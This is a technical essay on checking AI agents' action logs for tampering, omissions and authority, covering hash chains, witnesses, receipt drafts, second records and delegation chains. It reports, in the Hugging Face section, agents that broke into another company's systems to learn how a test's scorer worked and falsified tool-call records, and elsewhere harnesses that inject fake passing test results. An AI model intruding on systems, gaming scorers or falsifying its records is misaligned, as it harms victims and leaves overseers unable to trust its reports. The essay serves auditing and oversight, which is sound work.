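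The client and the regulator could compare checkpoints to discover whether they hold conflicting versions of the log. Two different roots for the same log at the same size, both signed with the firm's key, prove that the key's holder signed conflicting histories. But the client and the regulator may not know of each other.

Witnesses can make the comparison for them. A witness keeps the latest checkpoint it has accepted from the log. When the operator submits a newer one, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two and countersigns only if the proof holds. Once it has countersigned a checkpoint from the client's copy, it will refuse one from the regulator's copy. This protects readers who insist on the countersignature. The witness handles only hashes and sizes, so it does not need to read the firm's confidential records.

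A dishonest witness could countersign two conflicting checkpoints, which is a reason to use several witnesses. If readers require countersignatures from three of five named witnesses, the two checkpoints need six in total, so at least one witness must have signed both. This protection depends on the witnesses being independent of the operator and of one another.

A witness that stores only the length and last hash of a chain, as in the halo-record design, can't tell whether a new hash extends the old history. A verifier who later obtains the full log can check it against every stored length and hash, but any rewriting may go unnoticed until then.

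### Independent timestamps

Policy P-7 requires a person to approve a grant before the agent sends the email, so a difference of a few minutes can change the verdict. Suppose the firm produces a signed approval for tx-23 dated an hour before the email. Someone could have written it a week later and backdated it. Sahu's draft warns that the time in a receipt comes only from the signer's clock, and that nobody should rely on it where an adversary controls the machine.

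An independent time-stamping authority can limit backdating. Under RFC 3161, a long-established internet protocol, the operator sends the authority the hash of a record, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The authority doesn't need to see the record. A token for the last hash in a chain also covers every earlier entry, so one request can protect a whole day's log.

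The token establishes the latest time at which someone could have created the record. If the approval is dated 6 March but the earliest token that covers it is from 13 March, only the firm's word supports the earlier date. The token does not establish an earliest time, because the firm may have kept the record for months before requesting the token. The operator can establish an earliest time for later entries by storing each token as an entry in the chain. Nobody can predict the authority's signature, so any entry that links back to a token must have been created after it.

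Even then, hourly tokens may be too coarse. If the authorization server logged an approval at 2:10 p.m. and the mail gateway logged the email at 2:20 p.m., the verifier still depends on the two systems' clocks to decide which came first.

A public transparency log can serve a similar purpose. Farley describes a working proof of concept that submits receipts to Rekor, a log run by the open-source project Sigstore. Rekor returns an inclusion proof and a signed time, so the verifier can rely on Rekor's operators rather than the firm for the time.

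### From intrusion logs to Certificate Transparency

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, 1999) describes an early version of these methods, designed to detect when an intruder takes over a machine and edits its log. The machine uses a new secret key for each entry, derives it from the previous key by a one-way procedure, and erases the old key. An intruder who arrives after entry 100 can't alter the first 100 without detection. A separate trusted machine holds the starting key and checks the log. The design helps an owner detect tampering by intruders, but it doesn't help an outsider who suspects the owner.

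Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach addressed that suspicion in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), which assumes that the log's keeper might be dishonest. In their design, auditors ask the keeper to prove that particular entries are still present and that the current log extends the one they saw before. A tree of hashes keeps these proofs short. Nian and colleagues credit this work as the cryptographic foundation of their requirement for evidence integrity.

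Certificate Transparency then applied the method to the web. A certificate identifies an encryption key as belonging to a particular website, so a fraudulent certificate can help an attacker impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public append-only logs, which a site's owner can search for certificates issued for the site that the owner didn't request. Farley uses the same tree construction as the original Certificate Transparency standard, and Steele and colleagues use the version from its successor.

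Far fewer outsiders can notice a discrepancy in a firm's agent log than in a certificate log, because the agent log is confidential. Anyone can read a certificate log, and many people have reason to.

### What a receipt for an agent's action contains

Hashes and signatures protect only the fields that a record includes. A receipt is a signed record of one action or decision, which a verifier can check without access to the system that made it. Designers disagree about what a receipt should include.

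Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, takes a broad view. AARM, published in February, specifies a system that intercepts an agent's actions before they run. Its receipt for tx-23 would have to include:

- the email tool, the operation, its parameters (among them the recipient) and the time;
- the session and the context that had built up in it;
- the identities of the user, the service account and the agent, with their privileges;
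- the decision, the policy that produced it and the reason;
- the approver, the approver's decision and its time, if the action needed approval;
- any deferral, with its reason and how it ended;
- the result of the action;
- a signature that a verifier can check offline.

The current Acta draft, from August 2026, focuses on the access decision. A decision receipt must identify its type, its issuer, the time, the tool and the outcome. The outcome can be to allow the action, deny it, limit its rate or hold it for approval. The table compares the two with Sahu's format.

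| Matter | AARM | Acta decision receipt | Sahu's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments such as the recipient | Required | Raw arguments forbidden; a hash is optional | A field for details is required, preferably filled with hashes and identifiers |
| Policy | Required | Hash of the policy is optional | No separate field |
| Identity of a human approver | Required where approval applies | No separate field | No separate field |
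| Result of the action | Required | Belongs in a later receipt | Success or failure is required |
| Link to the previous receipt | Not required | Optional | Required after the first receipt |

Acta's rule on arguments protects confidential data but makes some claims harder to check. A receipt that allows "email" doesn't show whether the message went to counsel or the press. If the receipt includes a hash of the tool's input, a verifier who obtains the input elsewhere can check it against the hash.

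Acta also has an optional commitment mode, in which each committed field becomes a leaf in a Merkle tree and the signed receipt contains the root. The issuer can later reveal one field with an inclusion proof and keep the others hidden. Each leaf includes a random value, or salt, of at least 16 bytes. Without the salt, a reader could hash a list of likely email addresses and see which one matched.

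The receipt's policy hash can tie a decision to an exact version of the rule. Acta specifies how to compute the hash from the policy files, so a verifier with version 3 of P-7 can recompute it. The draft instructs verifiers to compare it with the policy currently in force. That makes sense for a live request, but a verifier checking a claim about March has to use the version that applied then.

Farley also warns that an "allow" receipt does not prove that the action took place. The receipt records permission, but the tool may have failed or never run. For tx-23, the mail gateway's log would still be the evidence of delivery.

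AARM requires a signature on every receipt but doesn't require links between them, so an operator could delete one and leave the rest valid. It recommends a hash chain only for the session context. Errico also assumes that the AARM system and its key management are trustworthy. This is reasonable for a firm defending itself against a manipulated agent, but a verifier who suspects the firm can't make that assumption.

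### Competing drafts and the SCITT standards

The Acta and Sahu documents are individual Internet-Drafts, which are proposals that the IETF distributes but that have no standing as standards. Each expires within six months unless its author updates it, and each carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". A supplier who advertises compliance with either one is claiming to follow a proposal that may change or disappear.

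There are many competing draft formats for recording agents' actions. Sahu lists seven others, including Acta. The same record in JSON, a common text format for structured data, can be written with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, and each version has a different hash. Sahu computes each link from the exact bytes of the previous line, but Acta first rewrites the previous receipt in a standard form. A checker built for one would therefore report broken links in an intact log from the other.

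Versions of a single draft can differ too. By building a separate verifier, an outside reviewer found a contradiction in Acta about which bytes the signature covers, and the August revision corrects it. An evidence file should therefore name the exact version of the format that its receipts follow.

The IETF's work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has more formal standing. It describes a transparency service that checks a signed statement against a registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns proof that it did so. In SCITT, "receipt" means this proof from the log, not a record of an agent's action.

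*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines the overall design. The IETF published it in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track, and gave the COSE format for log proofs the same status that month. The web interface for these services, described in *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), was still a draft in May.

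Neither standard specifies what an agent's receipt must contain. Several of the competing drafts apply SCITT to agents, but they are still proposals. An operator can register a receipt in any format with a transparency service, so the verifier still has to check that the format includes the fields needed to verify the claim.

### The measured cost

Nian and colleagues cite a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call as evidence that such records are practical. The figure comes from an evaluation by Yuan and colleagues (2026) of their firewall, Aegis, over 1,000 consecutive interceptions. The overhead was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95 percent of calls and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent. It covers extracting the call's contents, a round trip to the firewall, classification and the policy check.

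The same process produced signed, hash-chained records, so the result shows that a firewall can keep such records and still be fast. The published breakdown doesn't show how much of the time went to signing or storage. The measurement also doesn't include an outside witness or time-stamping authority. Those services needn't delay every tool call, because an operator can send them one hash for the whole log at regular intervals.

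## Check that nothing is missing or invented

A log that nobody has altered can still omit an email the agent sent or include a test the agent never ran. Financial auditors treat these as separate problems. Completeness means the books contain every event, and occurrence means the events in the books happened. A verifier has to check an agent's records for both.

### Why the operator's records cannot show completeness

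Zhao and colleagues prove that the operator's own records, however carefully handled, cannot establish their own completeness. They call a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Suppose that two possible histories of March give the rule exactly the same records as input, but the claim is true in one history and false in the other. The rule must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the history in which the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong for the other. The same-records lemma is that a sound rule can return only "undecidable" in this situation.

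In the example below, the claim is that every email the agent sent had a valid grant. Emails a and b had one, but email c did not.

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Entries in the agent's log | a, b | a, b |
| Entries in the mail gateway's log | a, b | a, b, c |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |

A verifier who has only the agent's log cannot distinguish the two histories. One who also has the gateway's log can.

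The coverage corollary generalizes this example. Take any history in which the claim is true, and add one email that breaks the policy and that the agent leaves out of its log. If the independent records could stay the same, the rule's input is unchanged but the claim is now false, so by the lemma the rule can never return "supported".

The completeness corollary applies the same reasoning to a log with every available protection. The missing email doesn't change the entries the operator signed, so every signature is still valid and the hash chain is intact. A checkpoint held by an outside witness also matches, because it summarises only the entries the operator submitted.

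### What the proof assumes

The proof takes only a few lines, so its force depends on how well its model fits a real dispute. The model assumes that:

- the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never records an action it did not take;
- an independent writer, such as the mail gateway, accurately records what passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records;
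- an approval that an independent writer records under a signed-in account came from the holder of that account;
- a record described as complete contains every event of its kind in its period.

The assumption that nobody invents entries is unrealistic, since a programmer can make the harness write anything. Dropping the assumption would not make the operator's log more conclusive, because even more histories would fit the same records. It would weaken a finding of violation that relies on the agent's own entry, but an operator has little reason to invent a violation. Invented entries are a greater danger when the claim is that the agent did something reassuring, such as running a test before releasing a file.

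The assumptions about independent records are harder to satisfy in practice. An accurate gateway log is not enough if the agent can reach a webmail site, because it could send email c from there without the gateway recording it. Zhao and colleagues therefore present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. A verifier who relies on a gateway also needs evidence, such as that month's network rules, that the agent had no other way to send email.

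### Gaps in the records of real harnesses

Developers of agent software rarely provide a second record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log that the framework itself writes, and one of those adds a checksum over its own log. The other thirteen keep no such log.

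A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave the remaining framework partial credit. Human annotators did not recheck this finding. The sample also excludes closed-source products, so a firm's private system might do better.

The researchers then tested whether a hash chain would expose a harness that falsifies the record during a run. They added one to aider, a programming assistant, and modified the software to leave the model's reply out of the record in 14 runs and to add an invented statement from the model that every test had passed in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

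Unmodified software also left gaps in its records. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model made 412 tool calls, of which 37 were missing from the saved records. The gaps affected 19 of the runs, and nothing in the records indicated the omissions.

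SWE-agent had refused at least 35 of those 37 calls, so the gaps mostly concern attempts, not completed actions. Despite the gaps, the record might still support a claim about which files the agent changed, but it would not support a claim that the agent never tried to open a forbidden file.

The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from several harnesses would mislead a reader. Thirty-one of those records were from SWE-agent.

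### How often readers notice an alteration

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers could recognise a false record from its contents, using records from five harnesses working on fourteen programming tasks. The readers were models from three vendors and a panel of human volunteers who knew the researchers. Along with the harness's record, each model received the output of a failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end, neither of which the harness had written.

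The models usually worked out what the task had been about. They identified the fault in the code in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the finished code.

To test whether readers could detect tampering, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. They revised their method until a strong model that saw each original and its copy side by side could identify the altered one no more often than chance. The rates below therefore apply to careful alterations.

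| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Clean records judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini had a high detection rate, but it also wrongly flagged two in five clean records. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely did so, but it missed half of the alterations.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones, so neither model could tell the two groups apart.

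The invented statement about tests was easier to catch, because the record contained no test output to support it. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged it in all 14 records when asked whether the records were faithful. When asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the statement as the agent's own report in all 14. Reviewers therefore have to ask directly about inventions to catch them.

Each model also overstated the share of its citations that were corroborated, by 18 to 55 percentage points. This happened even though the researchers counted a citation as corroborated if it pointed to anything other than the agent's own words, including tool output that the harness had filed. A verifier who receives an audit report written by a model should therefore check who wrote each passage it cites.

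### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call a model and act on its environment, and Dai and colleagues placed a recorder at both points. One logs every request to the model and every reply. The other logs every program that starts and every file that changes, and in later tests also each program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. Another process copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, which exposes later edits.

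The resulting ledger is a second account of the run. Software splits the ledger and the harness's record into units and compares them. Each unit is a piece of the model's text, the arguments of a tool call or the output of a tool. A unit that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's record, and one that appears only in the harness's record was invented or rewritten.

A few mismatches have innocent causes. For instance, a harness may add its own error message, so each record format needs a short list of exemptions. The researchers define these by an entry's position and structure rather than its wording, which a dishonest harness could copy.

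The table gives the results when the software read one record at a time, without an original to compare it with.

| Test | False or altered records reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writes falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Records in five formats that the researchers had not used to write the rules | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with a new model, rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
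| Two more harnesses under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm among 115 records makes the software look more accurate than it is, because the researchers wrote some exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the software flagged 37 of the records. The result of 64 out of 66 is better evidence, because the researchers set every rule and exemption before those records existed.

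The software did report omissions in 15 of the 84 clean records, but these don't count as wrongly flagged because SWE-agent had really dropped the tool calls. The software also flagged all 199 clean records when the researchers compared each one with the ledger of a different run, so the rules were not so loose that they would accept anything.

### What the ledger misses

A harness can give false information to the model as well as to the reader. Dai and colleagues built a case in which the harness replaced a failing test's output with a passing result before the model or the record received it. The model side of the ledger therefore contained the false result too, but the environment side still had the test program's exit code. Checking that code exposed the substitution in all 11 runs where it occurred and produced no false positives in 14 runs without a substitution.

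The last tool output of a run is harder to check because the harness never sends it back to the model. The ledger records the program's exit code but not what it printed. In the 84-run test, the only rewritten entry the software missed was a last tool output. The software also does not check the prompts a harness writes, because no other party witnesses them.

To look for further weaknesses, the researchers gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add inventions that would escape notice. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same run succeeded, because the software checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. After a small repair, a stricter version that lets each ledger item account for only one entry stopped all 50 attempts in the second round. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from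 one harness.

The most serious limit for an outsider is that the design assumes whoever runs the ledger is honest. An operator who controls both accounts could change both. Dai and colleagues therefore obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. Where no such copy exists, they describe the ledger as a consistency check under the operator's control.

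All of this evidence comes from programming tasks of at most seven minutes, run by one research team. The ledger records programs and files on the agent's side, so a verifier would still need evidence from another source that an email like tx-23 was delivered.

### How to reconcile two records

The same two-way comparison works for emails, payments and other actions that leave a trace outside the harness. For the March claim about emails, a verifier can proceed as follows:

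1. Before opening either log, fix the scope, the fields that identify a match and any exemptions. For emails, the fields are the recipient, the attachment's hash and, if possible, a correlation identifier, which is a label that both systems attach to the same action.
2. Check that the gateway's log covers all of March and has no lost hours.
3. Take each delivery in the gateway's log and look for it in the agent's log.
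4. Take each email in the agent's log and look for it in the gateway's log.
5. Compare the remaining fields of each matched pair.
6. Use each entry for one match only. Otherwise, if the agent sent the same file to the same person twice but logged it once, the single entry would appear to account for both.
7. List every mismatch, with the explanations that remain open and the record that could decide between them.

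A mismatch does not by itself show misconduct, as the table illustrates.

| Mismatch | Possible explanations | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Only the gateway logged the email | The agent sent it outside the logged path, the log lost the entry, or a person used the same account | The gateway's identifier for the program that sent it |
| Only the agent's log contains the email | The harness invented the entry, the sending failed, or the email took another route | The recipient's copy or an error message from the mail system |
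| The two logs give different recipients or hashes | Someone changed an entry, or mail software altered the attachment in transit | The recipient's copy and the original document |

Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which a log may be missing an entry. A firm supplies a signed, hash-chained log that passes every check and contains three external emails with attachments. The gateway recorded four such emails from the agent's account. The authorization server has no grant for the fourth, but people at the firm could also have used the account, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable".

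If the gateway had recorded which program sent the fourth email, the verifier could have established whether the agent was responsible. If it was, and a complete grant log contained no matching grant, the email would contradict the firm's claim. Adding this one field to the gateway's log would therefore help the verifier more than adding another signature to the agent's log.

### Choosing a second writer

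A second writer is a party that the agent's operator does not control and that keeps its own record of the same actions by the agent. Several parties could do this, and their records cover different parts of an action.

| Second writer | What it can record | What it cannot establish | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Actions that pass through it, with details such as the recipient | Whether the agent used another route | It often belongs to the operator |
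| Model provider | Requests to the model and its replies | Whether a requested tool ran, or with what effect | It may lack copies of some calls, or may be the operator itself |
| Receiving service | Calls that reached it and its response | What the agent did elsewhere | It must agree to take part and could collude with the operator |

For tx-23, the model provider might have the model's request to email the press address, the gateway has evidence that the email left the firm, and the journalist's mail service might have evidence that it arrived. The gateway's log is the most useful for checking the March claim because it should include every external email, but the firm owns the gateway.

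An ordinary customer cannot change the provider's records, but these may also be incomplete. When Dai and colleagues later tested two harnesses that receive the model's replies as a stream, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other. Every copy matched, but about a quarter of the calls had no outside record to check against. For their main test, the researchers retrieved the copies within 24 hours. An investigator who asks months later may find that the provider no longer has them.

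Second records create privacy problems because they put confidential material in another place. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs and limit access and storage time. To settle a claim about attachments, a gateway often needs to store only hashes and recipients, not the documents themselves.

### Sello: receipts from the service that the agent calls

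Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an agent's call should sign the receipt for it. The protocol, called Sello, is meant for owners who do not trust the agent or the company that runs it. It works in these steps:

1. The agent presents a signed authorization token to a service. The token contains the owner's public encryption key, and because the issuer's signature covers that key, the agent cannot substitute another.
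2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it with the service's own key.
5. It submits the receipt to a public transparency log, whose checkpoints independent witnesses countersign.
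6. The owner later searches the log for the hash of the token, checks the proof and signature of each receipt, and decrypts it.

The agent and its operator do not have any of the services' signing keys, so they could not forge a receipt even if they fully controlled the harness. Someone who stole a service's key could forge one, and Sello has a separate rule to limit that damage.

Creating and checking receipts takes little computing time. On a laptop, the reference software took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. These figures leave out the time to submit receipts to a real log over a network. A service could submit them after answering the agent, so the agent would not have to wait.

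Figuera acknowledges that Sello does not guarantee a complete record. An agent that acts without calling a participating service produces no receipt, so the owner cannot tell it apart from an agent that did nothing. One suggested remedy is for designated services to issue receipts at regular intervals during a session, so that a gap would be suspicious. But the operator might block those receipts too, and nobody has built this extension.

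Receipts can also go missing between the log and the owner. An inclusion proof shows that a particular receipt is in the log, but not that a search returned every matching receipt. If the log contains twenty matching receipts and its operator returns ten, all ten will pass every check. Figuera suggests the owner could download and search the whole log, query several independent logs, or require the log to sign a statement that its results are complete. The first version of Sello guarantees none of these.

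A service could also collude with the operator and sign a receipt for an event that never happened. When an action involves several services, the owner can look for matching receipts from the others. This is a practical safeguard, but it doesn't prove that the event happened. Sello assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest.

These limits are more serious for a verifier outside the firm. For tx-23, the firm would be both the owner and the operator, so it would hold the key that decrypts the receipts and could choose which to disclose. The token's hash is visible on each encrypted receipt, so as a partial defence, a verifier who had the hash could search for matching receipts and ask the firm to decrypt every one. This works only if the log returns all of them and the firm discloses every token it gave the agent. Figuera also outlines a version that encrypts receipts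 to a regulator's key as well as the owner's.

If the agent sends its emails through the firm's own mail gateway, the gateway's receipt is another record from the firm. A receipt from the journalist's mail service would be more independent, but that service would have to adopt Sello.

Figuera says that no service had adopted the receipt protocol in 2026 and that none had a reason to. Services would do the work, and owners would get most of the benefit. This could change if the law required receipts, if payment systems settled only transactions that had them, or if customers were willing to pay more for services that issue them. For now, a verifier is more likely to find a useful second record in an existing gateway or billing system than in a receipt protocol.

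### What the records showed after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had records of the incident, and outside investigators examined part of the evidence.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the material that came from OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, containing more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, showing the agents' actions and reasoning.

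The investigators therefore had far more access than a verifier who works from evidence alone, but both main datasets came from OpenAI. OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so the provider's copies could not serve as an independent check on the operator. OpenAI also set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what is noted in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

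The investigators first planned to spend two days on site. They returned twice, in part because they had told OpenAI that their data was incomplete, and received a broader set of transcripts on the last visit. METR says it verified that the final datasets contained the vast majority of the relevant activity, but a small fraction was still missing.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had also falsified the record of a tool call so that it differed from what had run. The investigators found only small tests, but they could not rule out larger falsifications that were harder to detect. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable. The automated search for falsified calls missed several cases that the investigators knew about. Model readers also did poorly in *Hearsay*,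 although the records and the task were different.

Hugging Face could provide evidence that did not come from OpenAI's transcripts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company detected the intrusion by correlating signals in its own security data. Those records could establish that an intrusion had occurred and what the intruder had accessed. The public learned of the link to OpenAI five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, when OpenAI disclosed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

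Hugging Face's later technical timeline is less independent than it appears. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions from between 9 and 13 July, according to an extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It reconstructed them from the agent's logs on a code sandbox that the agent had used, so the most detailed part of the victim's account depends on records from the attacker's side. Fortune reports that OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. A verifier therefore cannot assume that the two companies are separate witnesses on every point where they agree.

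The accounts agree on when the intrusion ended. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on 13 July, and METR found that the transcripts supported this. But the accounts differ on the agents' purpose. Hugging Face inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the solutions to a test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Server logs can show which files an intruder opened, but they are much weaker evidence of why the intruder opened them.

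A full check would match each intrusion event in Hugging Face's server logs to an OpenAI transcript, and each action against Hugging Face in the transcripts to a log event. METR found that the transcripts cover most of the agents' activity, but its agreed scope excluded the extent of the security compromise, so this finding does not show whether the transcripts contain every action that reached Hugging Face.

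## Check that the agent was authorized to act

Two independent logs can both record that an email left the firm without showing that anyone authorized it. For tx-23, the agent's log and the mail gateway's log match on the recipient and the attachment, but the only sign of permission is the chat confirmation in the agent's own log.

### Asserted and demonstrated authority

A record merely asserts authority when it states that the agent had permission but contains nothing to back the statement up. A log field marked "approved", a chat confirmation and a label such as "on behalf of Alvarez" are assertions if the agent or its operator wrote them. To demonstrate authority, the operator has to produce a grant that passes four tests:

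- Someone entitled to give the permission issued it.
- It covers this particular act.
- It was in force when the agent acted.
- The verifier can trace it to a trust anchor, which is a verification key that the verifier accepted at the outset for reasons outside the evidence.

In the teaching case by Zhao and colleagues, an earlier email, tx-19, has such a grant. The agent's log entry for 4 March lists it as g-5531. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that Alvarez had approved g-5531 for the same recipient and attachment hash, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. The grant number in the agent's log only refers to the server's record. An invented number would look just as valid, and a reader would need the server's log to detect it.

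The agent's entry for another email, tx-31, lists no grant, and the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. No surviving record contains a grant for tx-31, but one may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable.

A working login to the mail system would not make tx-23 comply with policy P-7, although engineers often call an agent "authorized" when it holds a working password or token.

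Courts have long had the same difficulty with human agents. Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a litigant can use a statement against a company if the company authorized the speaker to make it, or if the company's agent or employee made it on a matter within the scope of that relationship. The court must consider the statement when deciding whether the speaker had that role, but the statement "does not by itself establish" the speaker's authority or the scope of the relationship, because otherwise anyone could become a company's spokesperson by claiming to be one.

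The rule covers which human statements a court may hear, so it does not determine whether software had permission to send an email, but the same reasoning applies. A verifier can use the agent's log to look for the grant of authority, but needs evidence from outside the agent before accepting that the grant exists.

### From "speaks for" to checkable proofs

Computer scientists worked out how to check authority long before AI agents existed. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) introduced a logic built on the relation "speaks for". If A speaks for B, the system treats A's requests as B's. A signing key can speak for a person, and a program can speak for its user, so a computer can trace the key that signed a message to a name on its list of permitted people. B has to grant this authority, and A can't acquire it just by claiming to speak for B.

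The basic "speaks for" relation is too broad for most delegation, because an agent that speaks for a manager can request anything the manager could. Lampson and colleagues restrict it with roles, which let a manager delegate only some powers, such as those of an office-supplies buyer.

*Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) connected keys directly to actions. Other systems first established who had signed a request and then looked up that person's rights. The paper's system, PolicyMaker, instead checks a request and its supporting signed credentials against the recipient's own policy. A credential could authorize a certain key to approve payments of up to 1,000 euros, and it would not need to name the person who holds the key.

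*Proof-Carrying Authentication* (1999), by Andrew Appel and Edward Felten, moves most of the work to the party that makes the request. The requester combines signed statements with the rules of a logic into a formal proof that it has permission, and the recipient checks the proof mechanically. Finding a proof can be hard, and no procedure always succeeds in a logic as general as the one they use.

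This division of labour suits a verifier without access. The operator knows where its grants are and should have to assemble them. The verifier needs only the proof, the trusted keys and a small checking program. A valid proof still depends on its starting assumptions, such as that a certain key belongs to the finance director.

### Seven checks on a delegation chain

An agent often receives its authority through several people or programs. The grants from the authority's original holder down to the agent form a delegation chain, and the verifier has to check every grant in it.

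| Check | What the verifier must establish | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Each issuer held the authority and had the right to pass it on | A manager delegates a power that company rules reserve for the finance director |
| Holder | The agent that acted is the one named in the last grant | A different agent used a copied token |
| Scope | The grant permits this kind of action, within its limits | The grant covers reading invoices, and the agent paid one |
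| Narrowing | No grant gives more than its issuer had | A manager with a limit of 5,000 euros grants 6,000 |
| Period | Every grant was in force at the time of the act | The agent paid a day after the grant ended |
| Revocation | Nobody had withdrawn a grant before the act | The manager cancelled the grant that morning |
| Arguments | The grant covers the details that determine the effect | The grant names one supplier, and the agent paid another |

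Suppose a finance director signs a grant that lets a manager approve supplier invoices of up to 5,000 euros each during 2026. The manager signs a second grant that lets an agent pay one supplier's invoices of up to 1,000 euros each during March. On 12 March, the agent signs an instruction to pay that supplier 1,200 euros.

All three signatures are valid. The manager had the right to delegate, the second grant names the agent that signed the payment, and the supplier is the right one. The second grant is narrower than the first, both were in force, and nobody had revoked either. But the agent's limit is the lowest in the chain, min(5,000, 1,000) = 1,000 euros. The payment exceeds that limit by 200 euros, so the agent had no authority to make it.

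The manager could have approved 1,200 euros but delegated only 1,000, and the agent cannot use authority that the manager kept. If the manager approves the payment afterwards, the company may accept the expense, but the agent still violated any policy that required prior approval. Finding that the agent exceeded its authority does not settle who bears the loss, which depends on the law and on what the company led the supplier to believe.

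The check is harder if the agent splits the bill into two payments of 600 euros, because each is within a limit of 1,000 euros per invoice. The second payment would take the total over a limit of 1,000 euros for the whole month, but the verifier can detect this only with a complete list of March payments.

Now suppose the manager had authorized the agent to spend up to 6,000 euros and the agent paid 4,800. A verifier who applies the lowest limit in the chain would accept the payment, because it is below the manager's own limit of 5,000, but one who rejects any grant that exceeds its issuer's authority would find that the agent had no valid grant. Both rules are reasonable, so the claim's decision rule has to specify which one applies before the check.

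Delegation chains that cross company boundaries are even harder to verify. According to *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), existing token systems were designed for a single trust domain and a few delegations, and they do not adequately express, limit or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly. A verifier would need grants and revocation records from every organisation along the chain. If any one organisation's records were missing, the verifier might be unable to reach a verdict.

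### Approval of the exact act

Many grants permit a type of action without specifying its details. A grant to "pay suppliers up to 1,000 euros" lets the agent choose the supplier, so paying 900 euros on a fraudulent invoice would comply with it. Policy P-7 is stricter because it ties each grant to one recipient and the hashes of the approved files.

Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on what a verifier can conclude without such details. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action along with the values that determine its effect. If the independent records do not show that approval for some action, or omit one of those values, a verifier using a sound decision rule cannot conclude that the claim is supported. This is because, as with missing emails, the same records would also fit a history in which nobody gave the approval.

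A record such as "Alvarez approved an email at 3:40 p.m." therefore cannot support a claim under P-7, even if the authorization server signed it. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a future standard bind each approval to the exact arguments it covers, and that the mail gateway check the grant before delivering an email. With that check, the gateway would have refused tx-23.

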